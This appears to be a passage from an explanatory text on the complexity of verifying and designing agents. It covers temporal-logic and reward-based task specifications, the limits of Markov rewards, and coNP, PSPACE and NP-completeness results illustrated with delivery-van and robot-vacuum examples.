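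Verification usually requires an agent to succeed on every run. Wooldridge and Dunne call a design problem "optimistic" if it requires only that at least one run succeed. This standard is usually too weak for a household robot, but it is the right one for asking whether a burglar has any way into a building. The search for counterexamples uses the same standard, because an agent fails to guarantee Ψ exactly when at least one of its runs satisfies ¬Ψ.

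The third standard requires the probability of success to exceed some threshold *p*:

$$\sum_{r\,:\,\Psi(r)=1}P(r\mid Ag,Env)\ >\ p$$

*P*(*r* | *Ag*, *Env*) is the probability that run *r* occurs when the agent acts in the environment. The sum of these probabilities over the successful runs is also the agent's expected utility if a successful run is worth 1 and a failed run 0. With a threshold of *p* = 0.4, every agent except *Ag*₂ passes. With *p* = 0.5, only *Ag*₃ passes, because a probability of 1/2 does not exceed 0.5.

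This standard requires probabilities that the set-valued function τ does not contain, and its verdict can depend on them. If the dispatcher chooses the northern bay nine times in ten, *Ag*₄ succeeds with probability 0.9 and *Ag*₁ with probability 0.1. The verdicts under the other two standards stay the same as long as both bays remain possible.

When runs can go on forever, success with probability 1 is weaker than success on every run. An agent that tosses a fair coin until it gets heads will stop with probability 1, but it never stops on the one run where every toss lands tails.

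### Temporal logic and automata

The Boolean formulas above record whether a run visited a state, but not when, so they cannot express the task of closing a door after going through it. They also apply to the whole run, so a van whose task is to deliver a crate and never break down fails even if it breaks down only after the delivery.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express order. Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Complexity and approximation studies of finding polynomially bounded length plans*, use it to state goals for planning. Its basic statements are about single states, such as "the door is closed", and it joins them with the usual "and", "or" and "not" and four operators for time. If *r*, *i* ⊨ φ means that formula φ is true at step *i* of run *r*, the operators have these definitions:

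$$\begin{aligned}
r,i\models\bigcirc\varphi &\iff r,i{+}1\models\varphi &&\text{(next)}\\
r,i\models\Diamond\varphi &\iff r,k\models\varphi\ \text{ for some } k\ge i &&\text{(eventually)}\\
r,i\models\Box\varphi &\iff r,k\models\varphi\ \text{ for all } k\ge i &&\text{(always)}\\
r,i\models\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi &\iff r,k\models\psi\ \text{ for some } k\ge i,\ \text{and } r,j\models\varphi\ \text{ whenever } i\le j<k &&\text{(until)}
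\end{aligned}$$

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Three common kinds of task are then

$$\Diamond\,\mathit{clean}\qquad\qquad \Box\,\neg\mathit{detected}\qquad\qquad \Box(\mathit{request}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\mathit{answer})$$

The first formula requires the flat to be clean eventually, and the second requires a spy plane never to be detected. The third requires an answer to every request, at the time of the request or later. The formula *clear* 𝒰 *reached* requires a robot to keep the space in front of it clear until it reaches its destination, and requires nothing after that.

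Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Baral and colleagues want a robot that opens a closed door to close it again eventually. The formula □(*closed* ∧ ○¬*closed* → ◇*closed*) requires nothing of the robot, because *closed* ∧ ○¬*closed* is true just before the door opens, when the door is still closed, and "eventually" includes the present. Baral and colleagues therefore replace ◇*closed* with ◇□*closed*, which requires the door to close and stay closed. This works for a plan that ends, but a robot that passes through the door every day forever would fail, even if it always closed the door behind it. Using ○◇*closed* would fix both problems.

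The meaning of a formula also depends on whether runs end. LTL normally applies to infinite runs, and a variant called LTLf applies to finite ones. In LTLf, as *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) defines it, ○φ is false at the last step, because there is no next state. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) gives a formula that changes its meaning completely:

$$\varphi\wedge\Box\big(\varphi\rightarrow(\bigcirc\neg\varphi)\wedge(\bigcirc\bigcirc\varphi)\big)$$

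On infinite runs, the formula requires φ to hold at every other step, like a beacon that flashes on and off. No finite run satisfies it, because each flash requires another two steps later. With this formula, no agent could succeed in a bounded environment, although building a flashing beacon is easy.

A task can also be specified with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one step at a time. To check that an agent has answered every request, an automaton needs two states, "nothing pending" and "pending". It starts in "nothing pending", moves to "pending" on an unanswered request, and moves back on an answer. A finite run succeeds if the automaton ends in "nothing pending". For infinite runs, a Büchi automaton can use the same states and moves, and a run succeeds if the automaton is in an accepting state, here "nothing pending", infinitely often. In this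 automaton, a single answer settles all outstanding requests. If each of *n* clients needs a separate answer, the automaton has to record which clients are waiting, which takes 2ⁿ states.

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, but the translation can take double-exponential time in the length of the formula, according to *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023). Automata can also express tasks that LTL cannot, such as making an even number of deliveries.

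A modeller can use an automaton to turn a task about order back into an achievement task. Each new state combines an environment state with an automaton state, and the goal is to finish with the automaton in an accepting state. For correct deliveries, the automaton records which bay the van used, so the fork becomes two states, as it did with the heavy crates. Achievement tasks can therefore express more than they seem to, though the environment may become much larger.

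### Conditions on more than one run

Suppose a rival company knows the agent's rule and watches the warehouses. It sees where the van arrives but not where it loaded, and the van's owner wants to keep the load secret. *Ag*₁ and *Ag*₄ keep it secret because each always drives to the same warehouse. With *Ag*₂ or *Ag*₃, the destination reveals the load.

No predicate Ψ on single runs can express this task. Ψ must accept both runs that end at *e*₄, since *Ag*₁ has to pass, and both runs that end at *e*₅, since *Ag*₄ has to pass. These are all the complete runs in the environment, so *Ag*₂ and *Ag*₃ pass too. Whether a run reveals the secret depends on which other runs the agent could have had, so verifying secrecy requires comparing runs.

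Scoring runs does not help either. Whatever the utilities, and whatever the odds of the two bays, the expected utilities satisfy

$$EU(Ag_1)+EU(Ag_4)=EU(Ag_2)+EU(Ag_3)$$

because each side counts the same four runs with the same weights. *Ag*₁ and *Ag*₄ therefore cannot both score higher than *Ag*₂ and *Ag*₃.

Some other tasks depend on what the agent could have done. Baral and colleagues give the example of driving from A to B so that there is always a petrol station within two steps, whether or not the route passes it. LTL cannot express this because it describes only the route taken. They therefore use branching-time logics, which can also state that another continuation exists. If the map is fixed, a modeller could instead label in advance the places that have a station nearby. This makes the task an ordinary maintenance task, but the labels are correct only for that map.

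### Tasks that no reward can express

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to maximise the expected total. A reward *k* steps ahead is usually multiplied by γᵏ for some γ below 1, so later rewards count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the latest step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.

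If the reward has to be Markov, the van's delivery task is a counterexample. Let *a* be the reward for driving on at the fork and *b* the reward for turning off. All four agents act in the same way before the fork, so they have the same expected reward *c* up to that point. With equally likely bays, their expected totals are

$$V(Ag_1)=c+\gamma^2a,\qquad V(Ag_4)=c+\gamma^2b,\qquad V(Ag_2)=V(Ag_3)=c+\gamma^2\,\frac{a+b}{2}$$

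The agent that delivers everything correctly gets the same total as the one that delivers everything wrongly, and it never scores higher than both agents that ignore the crates.

The problem here is that the state at the fork leaves out the crates. Abel and colleagues show that Markov rewards can fail even when every agent is reactive and so needs no memory. They distinguish what a designer wants from the reward that conveys it, and consider three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies (reactive agents), an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories (runs of a fixed length). For each definition, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho's later informal restatement, that every finite environment has such a task, is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, for instance, a reward of 1 for each acceptable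 action and 0 for any other can express any set of acceptable policies.

In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, with two states and two actions, the agent must take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal, both actions are optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task of always moving a robot in the same direction on a grid when any direction is acceptable.

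Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly every environment they found some sets that no reward could express. Most of the environments had four states and three actions. The share of sets that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A polynomial-time algorithm based on linear programming can find a suitable reward or report that none exists. But using it requires knowing the environment, and even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

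The answer depends on what counts as expressing a task. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the designer wants one particular policy, a suitable reward always exists, which gives +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what to do in every state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) objects more generally that defining goals as behaviour leaves the agent little to work out. It starts instead from preferences between histories, including gambles over histories.

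Bowling and colleagues first require the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not go round in circles.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

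Together the axioms guarantee a utility function on histories, and the reward for each step can be the resulting increase in utility. This reward may depend on the whole history. A Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which amounts to

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *t* · *h* is the history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h*, and γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1. Adding the same first step to two histories can therefore shrink or remove the difference in utility between them, but cannot reverse it. The delivery task breaks this rule because driving on at the fork is better after loading at the northern bay and worse after loading at the southern one. Secrecy already conflicts with the independence axiom, so even a reward based on the whole history cannot express it.

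Some reasonable goals break the standard axioms in other ways. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward cannot express goals that the designer cannot compare. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, since in practice training seldom finds the best one. They prove that a single Markov reward can replace several rewards only if it is a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, a single reward therefore cannot express a task that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. It also cannot express a task that judges an agent by its worst score. They reach similar conclusions about risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and about the instruction to always be able to return to the start.

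One remedy is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies. Another is to let the reward depend on earlier steps by using a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the run and determines the reward at each step. According to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), Markov rewards cannot in general replace an LTL task, even if the agent maximises its undiscounted long-run average reward, but a reward machine can be chosen so that any agent that is optimal for its average reward is also optimal for the LTL task.

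*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies that each can produce. LTL, reward machines with discounting and long-run average rewards can each express some objective that the other two cannot, so adding memory does not make one language best for everything. The most expressive languages are probably too hard to optimise in general. For the van, a small reward machine is enough. It records which bay the van used and gives a reward of 1 if the crate reaches the right warehouse, so *Ag*₂ scores highest.

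## How hard is it to check that a given agent will succeed?

An instance of the agent verification problem consists of an environment *Env* with a bound *b* on its runs, an agent *Ag* and a task specification Ψ. The answer is "yes" exactly when

$$\forall r\in C(Ag,Env)\quad \Psi(r)=1$$

where *C*(*Ag*, *Env*) is again the set of the agent's complete runs. Both *Ag* and τ are programs with clocks, so each takes polynomial time. Judging a run, which means working out Ψ(*r*), may take longer.

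Wooldridge and Dunne proved in 2001 that the difficulty of verification follows from the difficulty of judging a single run. Their theorems use the rungs of the polynomial hierarchy. Σₙ contains the questions with *n* alternating phrases that begin with "there is", and Πₙ contains those that begin with "for all". So Σ₁ is NP, Π₁ is coNP, and Σ₀, which has no such phrases, is P. The theorems are:

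- If judging a run is in Σₙ, verification is Πₙ₊₁-complete.
- If judging a run is PSPACE-complete, verification is also PSPACE-complete.

The word "complete" applies to a whole class of tasks, and some tasks in the class may be much easier to verify. For example, a task that every run satisfies takes no work. The theorems also require every run to be short enough to write down, which the bound *b* ensures.

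### One failing run is enough

For most of the tasks described so far, a program can judge a finite run in polynomial time by looking for a goal state, evaluating a Boolean or LTLf formula, or feeding the run to an automaton. For these tasks *n* is 0, so by the theorem verification is coNP-complete.

To see why verification is in coNP, consider what it takes for an agent to fail:

$$\exists r\in C(Ag,Env)\quad \Psi(r)=0$$

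Suppose someone presents a run and claims that the agent fails on it. Checking the claim takes five steps:

1. Check that the run starts in *e*₀.
2. At each step, run the agent's program on the history so far and compare its answer with the recorded action.
3. At each step, run the program for τ to check that the recorded next state is possible.
4. Check that the run is complete, because it has *b* actions or because no further action is possible.
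5. Check that Ψ gives 0.

A run with at most *b* actions has at most 2*b* + 1 entries, and every program involved takes polynomial time, so checking whether the agent fails on a given run also takes polynomial time. The problem is therefore in coNP, because whenever the answer is "no", a run on which the agent fails is a short counterexample that can be checked quickly.

Without the guess, finding a failing run can require an enormous search. If the environment makes 40 two-way choices, the agent has 2⁴⁰ runs, or about 1.1 trillion. Checking whether one run of 40 actions fails means running the agent's program 40 times, the program for τ 40 times and the program for Ψ once. Checking all the runs at a million a second would take almost 13 days.

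A tester who finds a failure can therefore prove it to anyone else with 81 short computations. There may be no similarly short proof that an agent always succeeds. If every successful agent had one, NP and coNP would be equal, which few complexity theorists expect.

### Why verification is coNP-hard

To prove hardness, we translate a known coNP-complete problem into verification. That problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. For example, the formula ¬*x* ∨ *y* ∨ *z* is false only when *x* is true and *y* and *z* are false.

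The environment needs three states, *e*₀, *T* and *F*, and one action, "wait". Whenever the agent waits, the next state may be either *T* or *F*. After three waits, the run has recorded a value for each variable. For example, this run makes *x* true and the others false:

$$e_0\ \ \mathit{wait}\ \ T\ \ \mathit{wait}\ \ F\ \ \mathit{wait}\ \ F$$

The task is to end up with values that make the formula true. The agent has eight runs and fails on this one, so it does not pass. If the formula also contained "∨ *x*", it would be true for every setting, and the agent would pass.

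The same construction works for any formula. A formula with *m* variables becomes an environment with three states, one action and a bound of *m*, together with a program that evaluates the formula. This translation takes little longer than reading the formula, so it is a polynomial-time reduction, and verification is coNP-hard.

The agent in this proof can only wait, so even a simple agent can be hard to verify. The difficulty comes from how many things can happen to it. Ten two-way choices give only 1,024 runs, which a computer can check one by one.

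Adding two states, *good* and *bad*, and one more wait makes the task simple as well. After the last variable has its value, the program for τ reads the whole run, evaluates the formula, and returns *good* if the formula is true and *bad* if it is false. The agent then only has to reach *good* (an achievement task) or avoid *bad* (a maintenance task). So verification is coNP-complete even for a single achievement or maintenance task, provided that the environment can be history-dependent and its description is a program.

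Stewart's summary of the earlier work includes agent verification among the problems that "turn out to be PSPACE-complete". This is true of verification when judging a run is PSPACE-complete, but not for achievement and maintenance tasks, unless coNP and PSPACE are the same class. Design is PSPACE-complete even for these simple tasks. Stewart's description of the interaction as a game explains the difference. A designer must find a strategy that beats every reply, whereas a verifier already has the agent's strategy and only has to consider the replies.

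### Tasks whose success is hard to judge

A robot at a depot accepts or refuses parcels according to a fixed rule. At the end of the day, all the parcels it has accepted must fit into the available lorries. Checking a proposed loading plan is quick, so judging a run is in NP, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds a plan when one exists. Verifying the robot means deciding whether a working loading plan exists for every series of parcels that customers may send.

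Let *R*(*r*, *y*) mean that plan *y* works for the parcels accepted in run *r*. The robot fails exactly when

$$\exists r\ \forall y\ \ \neg R(r,y)$$

Whether the robot can fail is therefore a Σ₂ question, and whether it always succeeds is a Π₂ question. A series of parcels is no longer a convincing counterexample on its own, because someone also has to show that every possible loading plan fails. The same argument works higher up the hierarchy. If success is defined with *n* alternating phrases beginning with "there is", failure has *n* beginning with "for all". Putting "there is a run" in front makes *n* + 1.

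The hardness proof also works here. It starts from a question of the form "for all *x*, is there a *y* such that the formula is true?", where *x* and *y* are groups of variables. As before, the run records values for the variables in *x*. The task is to end with values for which some setting of *y* makes the formula true. The agent succeeds on every run exactly when the answer to the question is "yes".

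Suppose an agent hands out keys to employees, and the building's owner wants no group of up to *k* employees to have a full set between them. If *k* is part of the input, judging a run is in coNP, because a group with a full set is a short proof of failure. Verifying the agent means checking that, for every run and for every such group, some key is missing. The two "for all" conditions can be merged into one, since a counterexample is a run together with a group that has a full set, so verification is also in coNP.

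Judging a run is in NP for the parcels and in coNP for the keys. These classes are on the same level of the polynomial hierarchy, but moving from judging a run to verifying an agent adds a quantifier alternation only for the parcels. Wooldridge and Dunne's theorem for Σₙ does not show this difference. It applies to the keys with *n* = 2, because every problem in coNP is also in Σ₂, but it then gives Π₃, which is two levels too high. A modeller may therefore get an easier verification problem if they can define success as the absence of something bad rather than the existence of something good.

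Judging a task can be PSPACE-complete, for example when each run ends in a board game position and succeeds if the first player can force a win from there. The board must be able to grow, since a fixed board has only finitely many positions. A program can judge the runs one after another, reusing the same polynomial amount of memory, so verification is still in PSPACE. Verification is also PSPACE-hard, because an environment may have only one run, and then verifying the agent means judging that run's final position.

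### How the encoding changes the answer

The coNP-hardness proof for achievement and maintenance used a program for τ that reads the whole run, but many environments are simpler. This table gives the difficulty of verifying a reactive agent under several combinations of encoding, task and run length. In the first four rows, the environment is history-independent and is given as a list of its states and transitions.

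| Encoding of the environment | Task | Length of runs | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of states and transitions | Reach or avoid a set of states | Any | NL-complete |
| List of states and transitions | Boolean formula about visited states | Any | coNP-complete |
| List of states and transitions | Temporal formula | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| List of states and transitions | Temporal formula | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
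| Program that reads the whole run | Reach or avoid a set of states | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Program that reads the current values of *n* variables | Reach or avoid a set of states | Unlimited | PSPACE-complete |

#### Searching a graph

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner in the example with the cat follows a reactive rule. If the room it is in is dirty, it cleans it, and otherwise it crosses to the other room. There are eight states, each given by the robot's position and whether each room is dirty. Each time the robot crosses, the cat may muddy the room the robot has just left. Over 40 crossings the cat can act in 2⁴⁰ ways, so there are again about 1.1 trillion runs.

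But we can check them all together by drawing an arrow from each state to the states that may follow, because the robot's rule fixes one action in each state. For a maintenance task, the agent fails exactly when some path of arrows leads from *e*₀ to a bad state. For an achievement task, we delete the goal states and look for a path that avoids them, either by reaching a dead end or by continuing until the bound (or forever, if there is no bound).

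If the goal is to have both rooms clean at once, two of the eight states are goals. Eight arrows leave the other six states, and four of these arrows form a loop. The robot cleans the kitchen, crosses to the hall while the cat muddies the kitchen, cleans the hall, and crosses back while the cat muddies the hall. Both rooms are then dirty and the robot is in the kitchen, as at the start. After checking a handful of arrows, the search has found a way for the robot to fail.

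This works because what can happen next depends only on the current state, and a run's success depends only on whether it has visited a goal. If two runs reach the same state without having visited a goal, the search can treat them as one. Checking whether a path exists is the one-way-street problem, which is complete for NL. Verification means checking that no such path exists. This is also in NL, because Immerman and Szelepcsényi proved in the 1980s that NL contains the opposite of each of its problems.

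An agent with internal states is not much harder to check if it has only a few of them. The search then uses pairs of an environment state and an internal state. The van needed five internal states to deliver every crate correctly, and its environment has six states, so there are at most 30 pairs. If the agent instead has 40 bits of memory, each environment state can be part of 1.1 trillion pairs.

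#### When the task is a formula

The graph search becomes harder when the task is a Boolean formula that grows with the input. To prove this, start with the problem of whether some setting of the variables makes a formula like this one true:

$$(x\vee y)\wedge(\neg x\vee y)\wedge(x\vee\neg y)$$

The formula has three clauses, each in brackets. The corresponding road map has a stage for each clause and a village for each entry in the clause. The van passes through *x* or *y* at the first stage, ¬*x* or *y* at the second, and *x* or ¬*y* at the third. Every village has a road to each village at the next stage, and the dispatcher chooses the route. Two villages are a forbidden pair if one stands for a variable and the other for its negation.

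A route without a forbidden pair passes through one entry from each clause, and no two of these entries contradict each other, so making them all true makes the whole formula true. Two of the eight routes have no forbidden pair. One goes through *x*, *y*, *x* and the other through *y*, *y*, *x*, and both correspond to making *x* and *y* true.

Suppose the task is now to visit both villages of at least one forbidden pair. As a formula, the task is a list of conditions of the form *p* ∧ *q*, one for each pair, joined by "or". The van fails on exactly the two routes above. If the original formula had a fourth clause, (¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*), no setting would make it true, and the van would succeed on all 16 routes. So the van is guaranteed to succeed exactly when no setting makes the original formula true. Deciding that is coNP-complete for formulas with three entries in each clause, so verification is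 coNP-hard, even though the van makes no choices and the road map is a short list.

A search can still handle a task formula with few variables, even in quite a large environment. Along with each state, it has to record which variables the run has already made true, so *k* variables can produce up to 2ᵏ copies of each state. That means up to two copies for a single achievement task, eight for three variables and 1.1 trillion for 40.

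Temporal formulas are similarly hard to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for agents built on language models, describes model checking for a single agent as taking time polynomial in the size of the model, though combining the model with an automaton for the task can take time exponential in the length of the formula. For a ten-symbol formula and a model with a million states, exponential growth in the length of the formula is less of a problem than exponential growth in the size of the model would be.

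#### When the counterexample is too long

Stewart cites a result that model checking LTL on an explicit graph is PSPACE-complete. This is consistent with Wooldridge and Dunne's theorem, which assumes runs of polynomial length. Under that assumption, verification for LTL tasks is in coNP, because any failing run is a short counterexample that can be checked against the formula in polynomial time. Without a bound, even the shortest failing run may be exponentially long. For example, a fairly short formula can describe a run that writes out every 40-digit binary number in order. If the task is to avoid doing so, every failing run has at least 44 trillion digits, which is too long for the short counterexample that coNP requires.

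Runs can also become very long when a program describes the environment by variables instead of listing its states. Forty on-off switches have 2⁴⁰ possible settings, but a few lines of code may be enough to describe how each action changes them. An agent may have to pass through most of the other settings before it reaches a bad one. Saribatur (2016) studied reactive agents in such compact models and found that verifying them is PSPACE-complete.

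As with the map of one-way streets, a search that guesses one step at a time needs to store only the current setting and a step counter, here about 40 bits each. Any reachable bad setting can be reached in fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, so the search can stop after that many. By Savitch's theorem, which Stewart also uses, a machine can search without guessing if it has roughly the square of that memory. This is still only a few thousand bits, but the search may take exponential time.

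For one agent in one environment, the encoding does not necessarily change the amount of work. A graph search over all the settings of the 40 switches takes about a trillion steps, which is linear in the size of the graph but exponential in the size of the program. The same search therefore counts as easy with one encoding and hard with the other. Storing all the settings at five bytes each would take 5.5 terabytes, so a bound that is polynomial in the size of that list is of little practical use to a modeller who has written a one-page program.

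The compact description helps only if the verifier can use its structure. Saribatur groups states that the agent cannot distinguish, leaving out information irrelevant to its behaviour. In Wooldridge's thermostat example, this would combine states that differ only in who is Prime Minister, halving the number of states. The grouping must not hide anything that matters for the task or what happens next. For example, the thermostat cannot detect an open window, but leaving out the window could make a cold room look certain to warm up.

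A model can also be described compactly as several programs running side by side. Checking a branching-time formula is PSPACE-complete for such a description, compared with P-complete for a list of states. Lomuscio and Raimondi study these models in *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications*.

### How to read a hardness result

All these results are about the worst case, and engineers can solve many easier instances. In bounded model checking, for example, an engineer writes the first *b* steps of a system as one formula. It has variables for the state at each step, conditions that make each state follow from the one before, and a condition that the task fails. A SAT solver then looks for values of the variables that make the formula true. If it finds them, they describe a failing run. If it proves that none exist, the agent succeeds on every run of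 up to *b* steps.

A proof can also be very short even when the model is very large. Suppose one of the 40 switches controls a heater and another a valve, and the heater must never be on while the valve is closed. Only the agent can operate these two switches. Its program turns the heater on only if the valve is open, and closes the valve only if the heater is off. The heater is off at the start, and no single action can break the rule if it holds beforehand, so the rule always holds. This proof doesn't depend on the other 38 switches or the length of the run. But this method requires finding a condition that every action preserves, and some systems may not have a short one.

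Until October 2026, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to draw a stronger conclusion from NP- or coNP-hardness. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. More precisely, the claim was that there is some δ > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in less than about 2^(δ*n*) steps. (3-SAT formulas have at most three entries in each clause.) P ≠ NP is weaker because it only rules out polynomial time. A running time of 2^√*n*, for instance, grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^(δ*n*).

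A reduction could extend the hypothesis to verifying agents. The hardness proof with the waiting agent turns a formula with *m* variables into an environment with *m* two-way choices. If 3-SAT took 2^(δ*m*) steps, any general method for verifying agents would also take time exponential in the number of choices in the worst case.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, 2026, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered it two days later on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, in a post called "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, with a proof written in Lean and checked by computer. In $2^{o(n)}$, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. The argument in the previous paragraph therefore fails, and coNP-hardness alone is not a reason to believe that verification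 takes exponential time.

It is still a reason to believe that verification takes more than polynomial time. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, points out that refuting the hypothesis does not establish P = NP, which remains an open question. The refutation does not affect the completeness results, because Wooldridge and Dunne's reductions did not use the hypothesis. It also does not affect the proof that EXPTIME is larger than P.

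The new algorithms will not speed up verification in practice. According to Aaronson (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*), where *n* is the number of variables. The exponent is still almost proportional to *n*, because √log *n* only rises from about 2.6 for a thousand variables to 3.7 for a million. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, since that number has more than 39,000 digits.

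Translating an agent into 3-SAT also adds variables, because the formula has to describe the intermediate steps in the computations of the agent, the environment and the task. An environment that makes forty choices might need a formula with 10,000 variables. Even on Aaronson's estimate, and leaving out constants, solving that formula could take more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas the original agent has only about 10¹² runs to check.

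## How hard is it to find out whether any agent could succeed?

The input to the agent design problem is an environment *Env* with a bound *b* and a task specification Ψ, without an agent. The answer is "yes" exactly when

$$\exists Ag\ \ \forall r\in C(Ag,Env)\quad \Psi(r)=1$$

The question of whether any agent could succeed is the condition for verification with "there is an agent such that" in front. For tasks that are easy to judge, this is not necessarily a Σ₂ question, though it looks like one, because Σ₂ requires the agent's description to have polynomial length and an agent's full rule may be exponentially long.

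It is better to let the agent choose each action when it needs it. If every run lasts for *b* actions, the condition becomes

$$\exists a_0\ \forall s_1\ \exists a_1\ \forall s_2\ \cdots\ \exists a_{b-1}\ \forall s_b\quad \Psi(s_0\,a_0\,s_1\cdots s_b)=1$$

where each *s*ᵢ ranges over the states that τ allows at that point. This describes a game in which the agent and the environment take turns, and an agent that succeeds on every run is a winning strategy.

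In a bounded game, one side always has a winning strategy, so if no agent can guarantee success, a single rule for the environment defeats every agent. In the two-room flat, the cat's rule is to muddy each room as soon as the robot leaves it. A real cat is not trying to stop the robot, so an agent may still succeed often even when none can guarantee success.

The difficulty of design depends on the environment as follows. In the history-independent rows, the input lists the states and transitions. In the other rows, τ is a program that reads the whole run.

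| Environment | Achievement tasks | Maintenance tasks |
|---|---|---|
| History-independent, bounded, deterministic | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| History-independent, bounded, non-deterministic | P-complete | P-complete |
| History-dependent, bounded, deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| History-dependent, bounded, non-deterministic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| History-dependent, unbounded | Undecidable, but semi-decidable | Not even semi-decidable |

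A problem is semi-decidable if some algorithm eventually answers "yes" when that is correct, but may run forever when the answer is "no". Wooldridge proved in 2000 that the agent design problem is PSPACE-complete in the most general bounded case, for both achievement and maintenance tasks.

### Turning a formula into an environment

The proof that design is PSPACE-hard starts from quantified Boolean formulas, in which "there is" or "for all" precedes each variable. A formula that begins with ∃*x* is true if the rest is true for at least one value of *x*, and one that begins with ∀*x* is true if the rest is true for both values. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete, as Krötzsch (2024), in *Complexity Theory*, shows. Here is an example with three variables:

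$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \exists z\quad (x\vee y)\wedge(y\vee z)\wedge(\neg y\vee\neg z)$$

The last two clauses require exactly one of *y* and *z* to be true.

The corresponding environment has five states, *e*₀, *t*, *f*, *good* and *bad*, and two actions, T and F. The agent's first action sets *x*. The environment then moves to *t* or *f*, which makes *y* true or false. The agent's second action sets *z*, and τ returns *good* or *bad* as in the hardness proof for verification. For example, the run *e*₀ T *f* T *good* makes *x* true, *y* false and *z* true.

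Just before the second action, there are four possible histories:

| First action (*x*) | Environment's reply (*y*) | Result of T (*z* true) | Result of F (*z* false) | Can the agent still win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | *t* | *bad* | *good* | yes, with F |
| T | *f* | *good* | *bad* | yes, with T |
| F | *t* | *bad* | *good* | yes, with F |
| F | *f* | *bad* | *bad* | no |

The agent has to start with T, because after F the environment can reply with *f* and win. The agent then has to choose the opposite of the environment's choice. There are eight possible agents, because each has two options for its first action and two for its reply to each of *t* and *f*. Only one of the eight succeeds on every run.

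If the formula began with ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y* instead, the agent would have to choose *z* before seeing *y*, and no agent could succeed.

The same construction works for any number of variables. Adding dummy variables can make "there is" and "for all" alternate strictly. The number of states and actions stays the same however long the formula is. The task can be to reach *good* or to avoid *bad*, so design is PSPACE-hard for both achievement and maintenance.

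Design is also in PSPACE, because a program can search the game one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory. But the search may take exponential time. If the agent takes 40 actions and each side has two options at every step, there are 4⁴⁰ lines of play, or about 10²⁴. Verifying one agent in the same environment means checking only 2⁴⁰ runs, or about 10¹².

The search also yields a successful agent with a short program. At each step, this agent repeats the search from the current run and picks an action that still wins, so it doesn't need an enormous table of actions. But each decision may take exponential time. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, remarks that robots presumably do not have time for intractable computations.

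If the environment is deterministic, the "for all" phrases disappear and the agent sets every variable, so the formula problem becomes SAT. Each agent has only one run, and a list of at most *b* actions is a short proof that some agent succeeds. Design is therefore NP-complete, although verifying a given agent in a deterministic environment takes polynomial time.

### Working backwards from the goal

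In a history-independent environment, an algorithm can solve the game for each state instead of each run, much as the graph search does for verification. For an achievement task, the method has three steps:

1. Mark every goal state.
2. Mark any other state in which some action has at least one possible result and leads only to marked states.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

An agent can guarantee success exactly when the method marks *e*₀.

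In the example with the robot and the cat, the task is to have both rooms clean at once. Of the eight states, step 1 marks the two in which both rooms are clean. Step 2 then marks the two in which the robot is in the only dirty room, because it can clean that room before the cat can act. The next round marks no more states. If both rooms are dirty, cleaning one leaves the robot in the clean room with the other still dirty, and when the robot crosses, the cat can make both dirty again.

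The robot starts with both rooms dirty, which is an unmarked state. No agent can guarantee success from there, however much memory it has, because the cat can always keep the robot in unmarked states, whatever the robot does. If the robot had started in the kitchen with the hall clean, one action would have been enough.

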